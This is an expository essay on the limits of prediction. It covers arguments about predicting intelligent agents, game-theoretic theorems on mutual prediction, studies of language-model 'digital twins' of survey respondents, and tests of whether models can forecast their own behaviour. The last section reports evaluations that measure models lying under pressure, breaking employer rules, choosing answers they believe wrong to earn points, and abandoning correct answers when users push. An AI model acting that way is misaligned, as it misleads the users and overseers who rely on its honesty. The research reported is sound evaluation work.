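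Some predictions about an agent require little knowledge of its goal. In an example Yampolskiy quotes, people discover a huge alien machine with superconducting cables. They could guess that the cables carry electricity efficiently without knowing what the electricity is for. Energy is useful for many goals, so an agent with almost any large ambition will probably try to get some.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested a different approach in his reply to Vinge. People will create the first superintelligence and may be able to influence its values. A forecaster could therefore list the values its creators are likely to hold and expect the world to end up in a state that fits one of them. This assumes that the creators will pass on their values, which the robot's trainers failed to do.

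Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suspect a general trade-off between intelligence and predictability. A more intelligent system uses better methods of prediction itself, so anyone who wants to predict it has to keep up with those methods. If a much simpler system could easily predict it, they suggest, it was not so intelligent after all. They support this with an argument about self-prediction:

1. No intelligent system can be certain what it will conclude from weighing up reasons before it has weighed them.
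2. If a simple program could determine with certainty whether an agent will act safely, a sufficiently intelligent agent could run that program on itself and know the relevant conclusion in advance.
3. No such program can therefore exist for a sufficiently intelligent agent.

The assumption about self-prediction is plausible for exact conclusions, but a safety program only has to determine a property of the conclusion. Someone about to add 48,216 and 7,394 already knows the sum will be even. Likewise, an assistant that can only choose among five harmless replies can know in advance that its choice will be harmless. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could answer that a generally intelligent agent chooses from a far wider range of actions, but that answer would limit their argument to agents with unrestricted options.

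They concede that the argument doesn't rule out probabilistic prediction, since a person can be fairly sure of not having ice cream for dinner without thinking it over. But they doubt that probabilities are good enough when human survival is at stake, unless someone can prove how large the error might be. They also cite a 1970 theorem, usually summarised as "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". They infer that a program able to control a highly intelligent AI system would have to be about as complex as that system, and perhaps as dangerous. However, the model only has to cover what the regulator controls, so a thermostat can keep a crowded room at 20°C without a model of anyone in it.

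The trade-off seems real when people try to predict an agent's exact actions without a copy of it, in fields where it is better than they are. But greater competence often makes outcomes easier to predict. An experienced driver who sets off for the airport will probably get there, while a learner is more likely to end up somewhere else. There is also some evidence from 2026 that more capable AI models act more coherently, which should make it easier to infer their goals from their past behavior.

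## Two agents that predict each other

A penalty taker who expects the goalkeeper to dive left will shoot right. A goalkeeper who foresees this will dive right, so the penalty taker should shoot left, and the reasoning never ends. Since the 1990s, game theorists have studied whether agents in this position, each trying to predict the other, can learn to do so from experience.

### Matching pennies

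In matching pennies, A and B each turn a penny to heads or tails at the same moment. If the pennies match, A wins a dollar from B, and if they differ, B wins a dollar from A. In a repeated game, they keep playing and both remember every earlier round. Game theorists call a player's policy a strategy.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player could do better by changing only their own. If A played heads 60% of the time, B could play tails every time and win 60% of the rounds, and A would then do better by switching to tails. The only equilibrium is for both to play heads with probability 50%, because neither can then improve by changing strategy alone.

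If both players know this equilibrium and expect the other to follow it, each can predict the other's probabilities exactly, though not the next move. Predicting those probabilities is much harder for players who start without knowing each other's strategies.

### A grain of truth

*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) shows that players can learn to predict each other's moves under certain conditions. Each player starts with probabilities for the opponent's possible strategies. After every round, the players use Bayes' rule to raise the probability of strategies that fit what happened and lower that of the others. They always choose what is best for them given these beliefs. If each player's initial beliefs contain a grain of truth, meaning some positive probability, however small, for the strategy the opponent really uses, the players will eventually predict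 the course of the game accurately and play almost as they would in a Nash equilibrium.

Even a tiny grain of truth limits how often B can surprise A. Suppose B's strategy involves no chance, and A initially gives that strategy a probability of one in a million. The probability A gives to B's sequence of moves can then never fall below one in a million, because the true strategy alone contributes that much. But each time A gives B's actual move a probability below one half, the probability of the sequence falls by more than half. Twenty such surprises would push it below one in a million, so A can have at most 19, however long the game lasts.

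Players in the prisoner's dilemma can have beliefs that meet the condition. In this game, each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both are better off if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose each player believes that the other will cooperate until some unknown round, or until somebody defects, and then defect forever. The best reply is to cooperate until the other seems likely to defect soon, and then defect forever. This reply is one of the strategies that the other player considers possible.

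Small changes can break such examples. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) point out in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that this one fails if the players also think their opponent might play "tit for tat", a strategy that cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. The best reply to this wider set of strategies is no longer in the set.

### Nachbar's objection

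The economist John Nachbar argued in 1997 that this difficulty is typical. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2003) gives an example in which each player is certain that the other plays heads with the same fixed probability in every round, but does not know that probability. Suppose B has played heads in 53 of the first 100 rounds of matching pennies. A concludes that B slightly favours heads, so A plays heads for certain. If B's share of heads later falls below half, A will play tails for certain. Unlike the tosses of a biased coin, A's moves depend on the history, and so do B's. Nachbar remarks that it is as though each player were certain of being the more sophisticated one.

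He proved that in a large class of repeated games, including matching pennies, no beliefs can meet three requirements at once. Learnability requires that each player can learn to predict any strategy they consider possible for the opponent. Consistency requires that each player has a best reply among the strategies the opponent considers possible. Diversity requires, roughly, that both players consider similar ranges of strategies possible, including simple variations on each strategy, such as swapping heads and tails.

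The proof gives each strategy an "evil twin", an opposing strategy against which it is a mistake. If A's strategy involves no chance, for example, its evil twin always plays the opposite of A's next move, much as Legg's sequences reverse each prediction, and A would lose every round. If A learned to predict the evil twin, A would see the mistake and change strategy. Diversity ensures that every strategy B considers possible for A has an evil twin that A considers possible for B. By learnability, A could learn to predict that twin, so none of the strategies B considers possible for A can be a best reply to A's beliefs, which contradicts consistency.

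Nachbar's theorem also covers players who randomise and players who accept a nearly optimal reply. Norman (2022) partly avoids the theorem's conclusion by requiring only that players can learn to predict opponents who play optimally. This makes rational learning possible in many games that the theorem covers, including coordination games, in which players want to make matching choices, such as driving on the same side of the road. It does not help in matching pennies, where one player's gain is the other's loss.

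### Foster and Young's prizes

Nachbar's players have beliefs about whole strategies, which they update by Bayes' rule. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, allow any method of learning from the opponent's moves. They replace the dollar in matching pennies with four prizes:

| | B plays heads | B plays tails |
|---|---|---|
| **A plays heads** | B buys A an ice cream cone | A buys B a coke |
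| **A plays tails** | A buys B a bag of chips | B buys A a milk shake |

Neither player knows how much the other likes each prize or minds paying for it. They play once a day. In the first ten days, B plays tails on odd days and heads on even days. A plays heads on days 1, 4, 5, 6, 8 and 10, and tails on the other four.

Suppose first that both players care only about the current day. B seems to be alternating, so A predicts tails for day 11 and, wanting to match, plays tails for certain. But if B predicts well, B foresees this and plays heads, and A's prediction is wrong. Any other pair of definite moves has the same problem, because one player would always want to switch. For both to predict well, at least one must randomise and the other must expect it.

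A rational player randomises only if both actions seem exactly equally good. Suppose the history leads B to expect heads from A with probability 0.127. If u stands for how much B values each result, B is indifferent only if

0.127 × u(buy cone) + 0.873 × u(eat chips) = 0.127 × u(drink coke) + 0.873 × u(buy shake)

If the chips are worth 2 to B and the coke 2.5, while buying the cone costs B 3 and buying the shake costs 4, then the left side is about 1.4 and the right side about −3.2, so B plays heads for certain. B would be indifferent only if A played heads with probability exactly 12/23, or about 0.522.

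Foster and Young assume that each player's tastes are drawn at random from a continuous range before the game. B's tastes determine the probability at which B is indifferent, but they cannot affect B's forecast of A. A does not know them, so they give B no information about what A will do beyond the public history. There are 4^10 = 1,048,576 possible ten-day histories, so B's method can produce at most about a million different forecasts for day 11. The chance that B's indifference probability exactly equals one of those forecasts is zero, and it remains zero when added up over all the days of an endless game. The players therefore almost certainly never have a reason to randomise, and every day at least one of them predicts badly.

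Patient players are harder to analyse because they may give up a prize today to influence what happens later. Foster and Young's proof for them uses the fact that one player's gain is almost exactly the other's loss. If both predicted well for a long stretch, neither could expect to come out much ahead. This means A can't be almost certain to play heads on any day of that stretch, because B would foresee it, win that day, and then protect the gain by tossing a fair coin every day afterwards. Both players must therefore randomise every day, which again requires them to be exactly indifferent between heads and tails, and this has probability zero.

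To state the general result, let p_t be a player's forecast of the opponent's probabilities in round t, and q_t the probabilities the opponent really uses. The player learns to predict if the mean squared error tends to zero:

(1/T) × Σ |p_t − q_t|² → 0 as T → ∞

where the sum runs over rounds 1 to T. This must hold for almost every way the game can unfold. The definition allows bad forecasts as long as they become rare, and does not require anyone to guess the result of a coin toss.

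The theorem covers two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss and every Nash equilibrium gives every action a positive probability. Each payoff includes a small random amount, drawn once from a continuous range. The players are perfectly rational, may be patient or impatient, and learn only from the actions they observe. If the random amounts are small enough, then for almost all payoffs it is certain that at least one player never learns to predict the other and that play never settles near a Nash equilibrium.

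Perfect rationality is a demanding assumption. A player who accepts a nearly best reply can randomise whenever two actions are close in value, which happens far more often than an exact tie. *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium* studies such players, who test their theory of the opponent against recent moves and replace it when it fails.

Foster and Young also stress that only the players have this trouble. Despite the paper's title, people outside the game may find perfectly rational agents easy to predict. Suppose each player assumes the opponent will keep playing each move as often as before, and chooses the best reply. In games like matching pennies, the long-run share of heads then approaches its equilibrium value, so an observer can forecast it well just by counting past moves. An observer who knew the players' preferences and method could even calculate every move in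 advance, because neither player chooses at random.

### Reflective oracles

If A and B know each other's programs, A might try to predict B by running B's program. But B's program then runs A's, which runs B's again, and neither ever finishes. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) compares this to a scene in *The Princess Bride* in which Vizzini has to guess which of two cups his opponent has poisoned, and tries to work out what the opponent expects him to think.

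Reflective oracles, which Benya Fallenstein and colleagues introduced in 2015, offer one way to avoid this circularity. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "Is the probability that program T outputs 1 greater than p?" T may itself consult the oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is smaller, but it may answer at random if the two are equal.

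A counterpredictive program asks the oracle whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than ½, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle says yes with probability a, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − a. If a were above ½, the program would output 1 less than half the time, so the oracle would always have to say no, and a would be 0. If a were below ½, the oracle would always have to say yes, and a would be 1. Only a = ½ is consistent. The program then outputs 1 exactly half the time, which is the only case in which the oracle may answer at random. The oracle is therefore right about the program's probabilities but does not predict its next output.

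Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used this device to build a large class of strategies with a grain of truth. The class contains every strategy that a program can carry out with the oracle's help, including those that an ordinary program can carry out. A player who considers all of these strategies possible can find a best reply by asking the oracle which action is worth more, and the oracle breaks ties at random. A program with access to the oracle can do this, so the best reply is also in the class.

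This does not contradict the earlier theorems, because the construction avoids some of their assumptions. As Wyeth and colleagues explain, Nachbar's theorem relies on a version of the diversity requirement in which every randomising strategy has a deterministic counterpart that only takes actions the original is reasonably likely to take. Some of the oracle's strategies have no such counterpart. Foster and Young draw payoffs from a continuous range, whereas the payoffs here must be computable by a program. The oracle also affects the players' beliefs enough to make two actions exactly equal in value, which can give players a reason to randomise.

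The 2016 paper concentrated on players who do not know the rules of the game. A player who always does what seems best may never try an action that looks dangerous, and so may never discover that it is safe. Leike and colleagues therefore used Thompson sampling, in which a player picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probability, acts on it for a while, and then picks again. Wyeth and colleagues, who include two of the three original authors, write that the earlier paper did not fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's own problem. They give one for players who know the game and choose what is best given their beliefs. In matching pennies, such players end up randomising about equally between heads and tails if they care mostly about the current round. The new paper also handles more than two actions and agents that are uncertain about their own future behaviour.

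Both papers show that a suitable reflective oracle is limit-computable. This means that a program can produce guesses that get as close as you like to the right answer, without ever indicating how close they are. The halting problem is limit-computable because a program can guess "runs forever" while it simulates another program, and change its guess to "halts" if the other program stops. The final guess is always right, but we can't always tell whether a guess of "runs forever" is final.

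A player who needs an answer before the next round therefore cannot rely on the oracle. No faster method would help either. If an ordinary program could calculate the oracle's answers to any desired accuracy, another program could calculate the answer about itself and do the opposite. Engineers could still run the approximation for a fixed time, but they would not know how large its error was.

The players must also use the same oracle. Reflective oracles may break ties differently, so players with different oracles could lose the grain of truth. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify for people in general, but suggest it might be more reasonable for members of a common culture.

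### Agents that resemble each other

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* uses reflective oracles for agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. Such an agent can learn about others from its own behaviour. For example, if two AI systems come from the same base model, one system's actions are evidence of what the other will do in a similar situation.

This can also change what the agents choose. Under standard game theory, two identical copies in a prisoner's dilemma should both defect, because neither copy's choice causes the other's. The agents in the paper treat their own choice as evidence, so each expects its copy to make the same choice. Since both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, both cooperate. Philosophers disagree about whether this way of choosing is rational. The prediction is sound for exact copies in the same situation, but becomes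 less reliable as the agents or their situations differ.

Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, applies Kalai and Lehrer's approach to language models. Kang argues that a language model behaves roughly as if it picked a plausible theory of its opponent at random and acted on it, as in Thompson sampling, instead of calculating a best reply to its beliefs. Kang proves that such agents eventually play almost as in a Nash equilibrium. But the proof assumes a grain of truth, and it excludes games such as rock-paper-scissors and matching pennies, in which mutual prediction is hardest.

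Kang tested the theory with the open model Qwen 3.5-27B in five repeated games, including the prisoner's dilemma and a game about marketing promotions. One version of the agent predicted only the opponent's next move. It often reached an equilibrium of the single-round game, but it did not sustain cooperation that depends on future rewards. A version that guessed the opponent's whole strategy and planned ahead did sustain it. But each agent played against a copy of itself, which is probably easier to predict than a model from another company.

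Another proposal is to expect less of the predictor. *Fixed points in mortal population games* describes infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning in which an agent may have only a partial model of its opponent. For example, the agent might be confident that the opponent never plays heads three times in a row, but have no opinion about anything else. It then prepares for the worst case that fits what it knows. Such a model is a property prediction, and it can be true even if the agent has never considered the opponent's actual strategy.

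### At most one perfect predictor

The results so far concern players who learn from each other's moves, but the physicist David Wolpert proved a limit that doesn't depend on how the predictors work. *Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) defines an inference device by its setup, which includes the question it has to answer, and its conclusion, which is yes or no. A device can infer a fact about the world if, for each value the fact could have, some setup guarantees a correct answer to whether the fact has that value.

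Two devices are distinguishable if every setup of one can occur together with every setup of the other. Wolpert proved that no two distinguishable devices can infer each other's conclusions. So in a group of devices that are all distinguishable from one another, at most one can infer all the others, because two such devices would have to infer each other.

Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, illustrates the theorem with two people, Bob and Alice. Suppose each can always infer the other's answer:

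1. Some setup lets Bob answer "will Alice say yes?" correctly. With this setup, Bob's answer is always the same as Alice's.
2. Some setup lets Alice answer "will Bob say no?" correctly. With this setup, Alice's answer is always the opposite of Bob's.
3. Bob and Alice are distinguishable, so both setups can occur together. Their answers would then have to be both the same and opposite, which is impossible.

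This is matching pennies again, with Bob trying to match and Alice trying to differ. Whatever they say, exactly one of them is right. If Bob is right 70% of the time when they face these two questions, Alice is right 30% of the time.

The theorem holds under any laws of physics and however powerful the devices are, even if they answer after the event. Its main assumptions are that both devices must be infallible and that their setups are independent. Bob and Alice could both be infallible if something ensured that they never faced this combination of questions. They may also both be excellent at predicting the weather, or even each other's behaviour most of the time.

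Wolpert proved a related result without assuming independent setups. One device strongly infers another if it can put the other into any setup and still correctly infer the other's conclusion. No two devices can strongly infer each other.

Neither theorem rules out one-way prediction. A tester may be able to predict every answer an assistant gives, as long as the assistant cannot do the same to the tester.

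## How well machines predict people

Forecasting how someone will fill in a questionnaire is a one-way prediction, and most recent experiments testing how well machines do it use digital twins. Researchers give a language model a real person's earlier answers, tell it to imitate that person, and compare its replies to new questions with the person's own. Twins look either almost as reliable as the people themselves or barely better than a model given no information about them, depending on the questions and the scoring.

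### Scoring a prediction

For multiple-choice questions, the usual score is the share of answers the predictor gets exactly right. For ratings on a scale, researchers often give partial credit:

accuracy = 1 − |forecast − answer| / range

On a scale from 1 to 7, the range is 6, so a forecast of 6 for someone who answers 5 is off by 1 and scores 1 − 1/6 = 0.833. A predictor can score high without any information about the person. If people's answers are spread evenly over a continuous scale, always guessing the midpoint scores 0.75 on average.

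Suppose four people rate how much control they feel over their lives, and two predictors try to guess their ratings:

| | Real answer | Predictor A | Predictor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Ben | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Chloe | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Dev | 5 | 4 | 6 |

Both predictors are off by one point every time, so both have an accuracy of 0.833. But A gives everyone the same forecast, while B ranks everyone correctly. Correlation across people captures this difference. It is 1 if the forecasts rise exactly in line with the answers and 0 if the two have no linear relationship. B's correlation is 1. A's is undefined because its forecasts never vary, and researchers usually count that as 0.

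People also change their answers. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, asked 1,052 American adults 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of attitudes and circumstances. When asked again two weeks later, they gave the same answer only 79.5% of the time. Many researchers therefore divide a twin's accuracy by people's own consistency, so a twin that is right 79.5% of the time scores 100%.

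Dividing accuracy by people's own consistency raises every predictor's score, even if the predictor uses no information about the individual. In this sample, guessing the most common answer to each question was right 59.3% of the time, which is 75% of people's own consistency. A twin that scores 85% on this measure is therefore only 10 percentage points above that guess.

A machine can predict a person's answers more accurately than the person repeats them. Suppose someone answers "yes" to a question 80% of the time, depending on their mood. Two of their answers will match 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but a predictor that always predicts "yes" will be right 80% of the time.

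### The Columbia study

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), mainly from Columbia University and published in Science Advances in 2026, is the broadest test of digital twins so far. The researchers ran 19 studies with 164 outcomes, such as how likely someone was to share a certain article or apply for a certain job, and registered the studies and outcomes in advance. The 1,784 participants had already answered more than 500 questions each about their personality, finances, reasoning and background. The researchers gave each twin all of its participant's answers, then ran it through the same new studies.

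The twins ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. For comparison, the researchers also gave the model only 14 demographic facts about each person, or nothing at all:

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The model without personal information closes about 28% of the gap between random answers and perfect accuracy. The full record raises this to 32%, and nearly all of that improvement comes from the demographic facts. (The model's correlation without personal information is above zero because some participants saw different versions of a question.)

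The full record helped more with ranking people, but a correlation of 0.197 is still low. On an outcome with that correlation, the twins' answers account for about 4% of the variation between people. Peng and colleagues compare the correlation to the one between height and intelligence. The twins did better on questions about personality and thinking skills than on politics and questions where one answer is more socially acceptable.

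Other models didn't help much. The researchers tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro, among others, but GPT-4.1 at temperature zero had the highest correlation, at 0.232.

### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues found five ways in which the twins' answers differed systematically from people's.

The twins were too similar to one another, and their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Their answers were also closer to those of the model with no personal information than to those of the people they were imitating, with average distances of 0.175 and 0.252 on a scale from 0 to 1.

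The digital twins also relied on stereotypes. Their answers were only 0.132 away from those of a model given only the person's demographics. Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors' of the people* describes this as answering like an average "woman" instead of a particular one.

The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. A company that tested a product on such twins would therefore learn least about poorer or less educated customers.

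The twins' answers also differed from those of their human counterparts in what they favored. They more often described people as fair and trustworthy, showed more willingness to pay taxes for everyone's healthcare, and were more positive about technology, for example on questions about algorithms that select job applicants.

Finally, the twins were too rational and knew too much. They gave correct answers where people made mistakes, and they failed to show some well-known human biases. For example, they strongly showed the default effect, people's tendency to stay with the option they already have, in a classic experiment but not in a newly designed one. This is probably because the model's training data described the classic experiment. A twin that matches people in a famous experiment therefore may not be able to predict what they will do in a new one.

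### Twins based on interviews

Park and colleagues got much better results. An AI interviewed each participant for about two hours about their life, work, health and politics, and the participant's twin received the transcript. Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* reported that these twins predicted participants' answers to the General Social Survey 85% as accurately as the participants repeated their own answers.

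Park and colleagues revised their paper in November 2026, using Anthropic's newer model Claude Opus 5.5. Simulated twins that had only a person's demographics were right 60.4% of the time, about as often as someone who always names the most common answer. Accuracy rose to 69.4% with the interview and to 72.8% with the interview and other survey answers. The 72.8% figure is 92% of the rate at which people matched their own answers when asked again. Three of the researchers have since founded a company that develops such simulations.

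The twins still missed much of what distinguishes people. On questions with ordered answers, such as "too little", "about right" and "too much", the best twins' answers correlated 0.64 with people's. Some of the shortfall comes from people's own inconsistency, because their first and second answers correlated only 0.76. Two runs of the same twins correlated 0.98. A standard correction removes the noise on both sides:

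0.64 / √(0.76 × 0.98) ≈ 0.74

If the twins had captured all the stable differences between people, this number would be 1.

The gap between the two studies comes partly from scoring. The 85% is a share of people's own consistency, while Columbia's 0.748 is average closeness on a scale. In an earlier test, twins from the same panel as Columbia's had an accuracy of about 0.72, or 88% of people's consistency, according to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026).

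The studies also calculated correlation differently. Peng and colleagues checked, for each question, whether the twins ranked people correctly. For personality and economic games, Park and colleagues' main measure compared each person's pattern of scores with their twin's. A predictor can do well on that measure without distinguishing between people, because nearly everyone gives more in one game than in another. In the economic games, their best twins had a correlation of 0.45 on the main measure but only 0.11 across people within each game. People's own responses two weeks apart had a correlation of 0.44 across people within each game.

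The most important difference is probably how close the questions were to the data. Park and colleagues removed 27 survey questions that resembled interview questions, but a life story still reveals a lot. For example, someone who says they have been on disability benefits for 17 years almost certainly has no supervisor at work. In a sample of 200 participants, people stated the answer to 10.5% of the survey questions in their interviews, and stated or implied the answer to 41.4%. The Columbia twins had to predict reactions to new situations that participants had mostly said nothing about.

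The economic games support this explanation. Participants played for real money and decided, for example, how much to give to a stranger. No participant said in the interview how they would play, and only 5.5% of cases offered any basis for guessing. Neither interviews nor surveys made the twins more accurate in these games, and the twins did no better than predicting the average choice in each game.

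But retrieval explains only part of the interview twins' accuracy. Even on survey questions that the interview neither answered nor clearly implied, they were about five percentage points more accurate than twins based on demographics.

Park and colleagues also checked for the distortions found in the Columbia study. Twins based on demographics again matched a model that knew nothing about the person more often (75%) than they matched the person (61%). Twins based on interviews and survey answers matched the person more often (73%) than that model (64%), and the accuracy gap between education groups shrank from 6.9 to 2.7 percentage points. But the twins were still too rational in the economic games, and they exaggerated the effects in five psychology experiments by a median factor of 4.9, so a researcher who relied on them to plan a study would recruit far too few participants.

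### Other twins built on recent models

Several other groups have tested twins built on models from 2026. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used a Dutch panel that surveys the same people year after year. They built twins from answers given before 2023 and tested them on later ones. On questions from the panel's regular surveys, GPT-5.4 was right 47.8% of the time with no personal information. The best twin, which used Gemini 3 Flash and could look up relevant earlier answers, was right 53.6% of the time. The twins were most accurate for people with common patterns of answers and on questions that most people answer alike, where knowing the individual matters least.

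Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested openly available models, including DeepSeek V4-Flash, on the panel behind the Columbia twins. Accuracy was 67.8% to 72.0%, but most correlations across people were below 0.30. The twins again made too few human errors. In a scenario designed to show that people fear harm from acting more than harm from doing nothing, about 45% of people typically refuse a vaccine. Among the twins of five models, 0.2% to 9.4% refused. DeepSeek V4-Flash came closest to people overall and reproduced 11 of 16 known biases, while the other models reproduced five to seven.

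*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports a similar problem with predicting personality from people's writing. In many cases the average error was low because the model's guesses stayed close to the typical person.

### Centaur

Most twins use a general-purpose model, but Marcel Binz and colleagues built Centaur, presented in Nature in 2025, by further training Meta's language model Llama on more than 10 million choices that over 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than existing psychological models did. It also worked when the researchers changed an experiment's cover story or rules, and in a type of task that was not in its training.

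Critics doubted that Centaur had learned how people think. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that it could recall 256 digits in a memory test, whereas people usually manage about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions of some experiments with an order to always choose the same option. In some tasks Centaur still predicted people's original choices better than the older models, which suggests that it relied on patterns in the sequence of choices and made little use of the instructions.

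In Centaur's defense, it was trained on people's choices in experiments, and it seems a forecast can be accurate without imitating the process behind the choice. But a predictor that ignores the instructions will fail when new instructions change what people do.

Centaur predicts what people in an experiment tend to do, which is different from predicting what a particular person will do. When Peng and colleagues used it to build digital twins of individual people, the twins performed worse than those built on GPT. The researchers suggest the cause may be Centaur's older Llama base model, the format of their questions, or the difference between their studies and Centaur's training data.

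The idea of training on human behaviour may still be sound. *Synthetic Personalities* describes a newer collection of tests, Psych-201, on which models became less like people after post-training. This is the stage that turns a text predictor into a helpful assistant. Assistants are supposed to be knowledgeable and consistent, which makes it harder for them to imitate people who are neither.

### Simulated societies

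Predicting how a group behaves over time is harder than predicting single answers, because each person reacts to what the others have just done. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) had copies of 12 openly available models play games for which human results exist.

In the public-goods game, four players each receive 20 points a round and decide how many to put into a common pool. Each point in the pool gives every player 0.4 points, so the group gets 1.6 points but the contributor gets back only 0.4. People typically contribute about half their points at first and about 15% by the end of ten rounds, as those who contribute tire of those who don't.

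Of the 11 models with complete results, 8 came close to the human average in the first round, but none did in the last. Seven models contributed more at the end than at the start, three contributed the same, and only one contributed less. Even the early agreement may mean little, because two of the eight models contributed exactly half on average in every run, which could simply be a preference for the middle.

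A much simpler program did better. Its players raise or lower their contributions depending on how much others contribute, and their contributions fell from 48% to 7%. The decline in human contributions is therefore not especially hard to predict, at least with the right rule.

Details that shouldn't matter also changed the models' choices. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, listing the same two actions in the opposite order reduced one model's rate of cooperation by 58 percentage points. The models were fairly small, able to run on a single consumer graphics card, and only one had special training in reasoning. Larger models may do better, but a study that simulates one society in one format gives little reason to expect real people to behave the same way.

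### Principle, data or method

None of these failures shows that predicting people is impossible in principle. The Columbia participants had answered before their twins did, so they couldn't have defied a forecast, and a questionnaire with a few options raises no problem of undecidability. People's inconsistency comes closest to a limit in principle, but a predictor who knew what had happened to someone in the two weeks between surveys could probably foresee some of the changes in their answers. Other changes may depend on tiny disturbances in the brain that no survey could record.

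Missing data explains much of the Columbia result. Peng and colleagues compared the twins with XGBoost, a standard method that combines many small decision trees. Unlike the twins, XGBoost could learn from other participants' answers to the question being tested. Even with the full records and 650 such participants, its correlation was below 0.29. The twins did as well as XGBoost with about 180 participants, which is respectable given that they had none of these answers to learn from. But 500 answers about a person's personality and finances apparently contain little information about how that person will react to, for example, an algorithm that screens job applicants. This partly supports Landgrebe and Smith's warning about predicting new behaviour from past data, though better questions might have helped.

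Weak methods account for some of the remaining error, because several researchers made more accurate predictions from the same data. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) describes a method that learns which earlier answers matter for which new questions. The small model GPT-5.4-nano predicted 62.3% of answers exactly when given only the selected answers, up from 57.3% with the full record. Park and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' answers to the survey, which raised its accuracy from 69.0% to 75.2%, higher than that of Claude Opus 5.5. In the economic games, however, the same training led the model to predict the same answer for nearly everyone.

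### How well people predict each other

These figures would mean more if we knew how well people do at the same tasks, but few studies have made the comparison. Peng and colleagues asked 68 experts, mostly scholars and managers, to predict average results in five of their experiments, both for people and for their twins, which are a language model's imitations of them. One experiment tested how many people would stay with a green energy plan if it was the default. The experts saw the result without the default and had to estimate the result with it. The real effect for people was within the margin of error of the experts' forecasts in all five experiments, but the effect for the twins was outside it in three.

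Those forecasts concern groups. The best-known comparison for individuals is about personality. In 2015 Wu Youyou, Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell used people's Facebook likes to predict their answers to a personality questionnaire. The computer's predictions correlated 0.56 with those answers, while a Facebook friend's judgements correlated 0.49. A simple statistical model can therefore judge some aspects of a person's character as well as a friend can. But the friend was describing the person's general character, which is easier than predicting what the person will do in a new situation. The Columbia study did not include a friend or spouse in its comparisons, so we don't know whether one would have beaten a correlation of 0.197.

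## How well people and machines predict AI systems

Anyone who wants to predict what an AI system will do in a new situation can ask it, study its past behavior, look at how similar systems behave, or try to work out what it believes. In tests from 2026, AI systems were poor at predicting their own behavior, and outsiders often did better.

### Asking the model

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested whether language models can predict their own behaviour. Their nine evaluations measure, for example, how often a model lies under pressure, breaks its employer's rules, or picks an answer it believes is wrong because that answer earns more points. They tested twelve model configurations: six small and medium-sized models, plus Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without step-by-step reasoning.

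One evaluation measures how easily a model gives in to a user. The model answers 20 exam questions in each of many subjects. The user then insists that a different option is correct, and the researchers measure how often the model gives up a correct answer. A forecaster estimates this rate for each subject, and the score is the correlation between the estimated and measured rates.

Blandfort and Pawar compared fifteen ways of making such forecasts. These are the average correlations for some of them:

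| Basis of the forecast | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model on itself, with its results under other conditions | 0.19 |
| The model on itself, with the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model on "capable AI agents in general", with the exact questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, with the exact questions | 0.35 |
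| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Given only a description, the models could predict almost nothing about their own behaviour. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, predicted that it would give in 0% of the time in every subject. Giving the models the exact questions improved their predictions, but these were at least as accurate when the researchers asked about AI agents in general rather than about the models themselves.

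Part of the shortfall comes from noise in the measurements. A model that abandons 30% of its answers in the long run may abandon 4 or 8 out of 20 instead of 6, and nobody could predict which. Blandfort and Pawar therefore calculated the highest correlation a perfect forecaster could expect for each model and evaluation, and excluded cases where it was too low. The models' forecasts about themselves typically reached about 27% of that maximum, even when the models were given the exact questions.

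The average of other models' answers predicted a model's behaviour better than its own answers did. This alone doesn't show that the model lacks self-knowledge, because averaging cancels some errors. A more direct control compares each model's answers with the behaviour of every model. If the answers contained self-knowledge, they should match the model's own behaviour more closely than that of other models. They correlated 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and 0.25 with the behaviour of the others. The answers seem to describe AI assistants in general, which models could have learned about from text.

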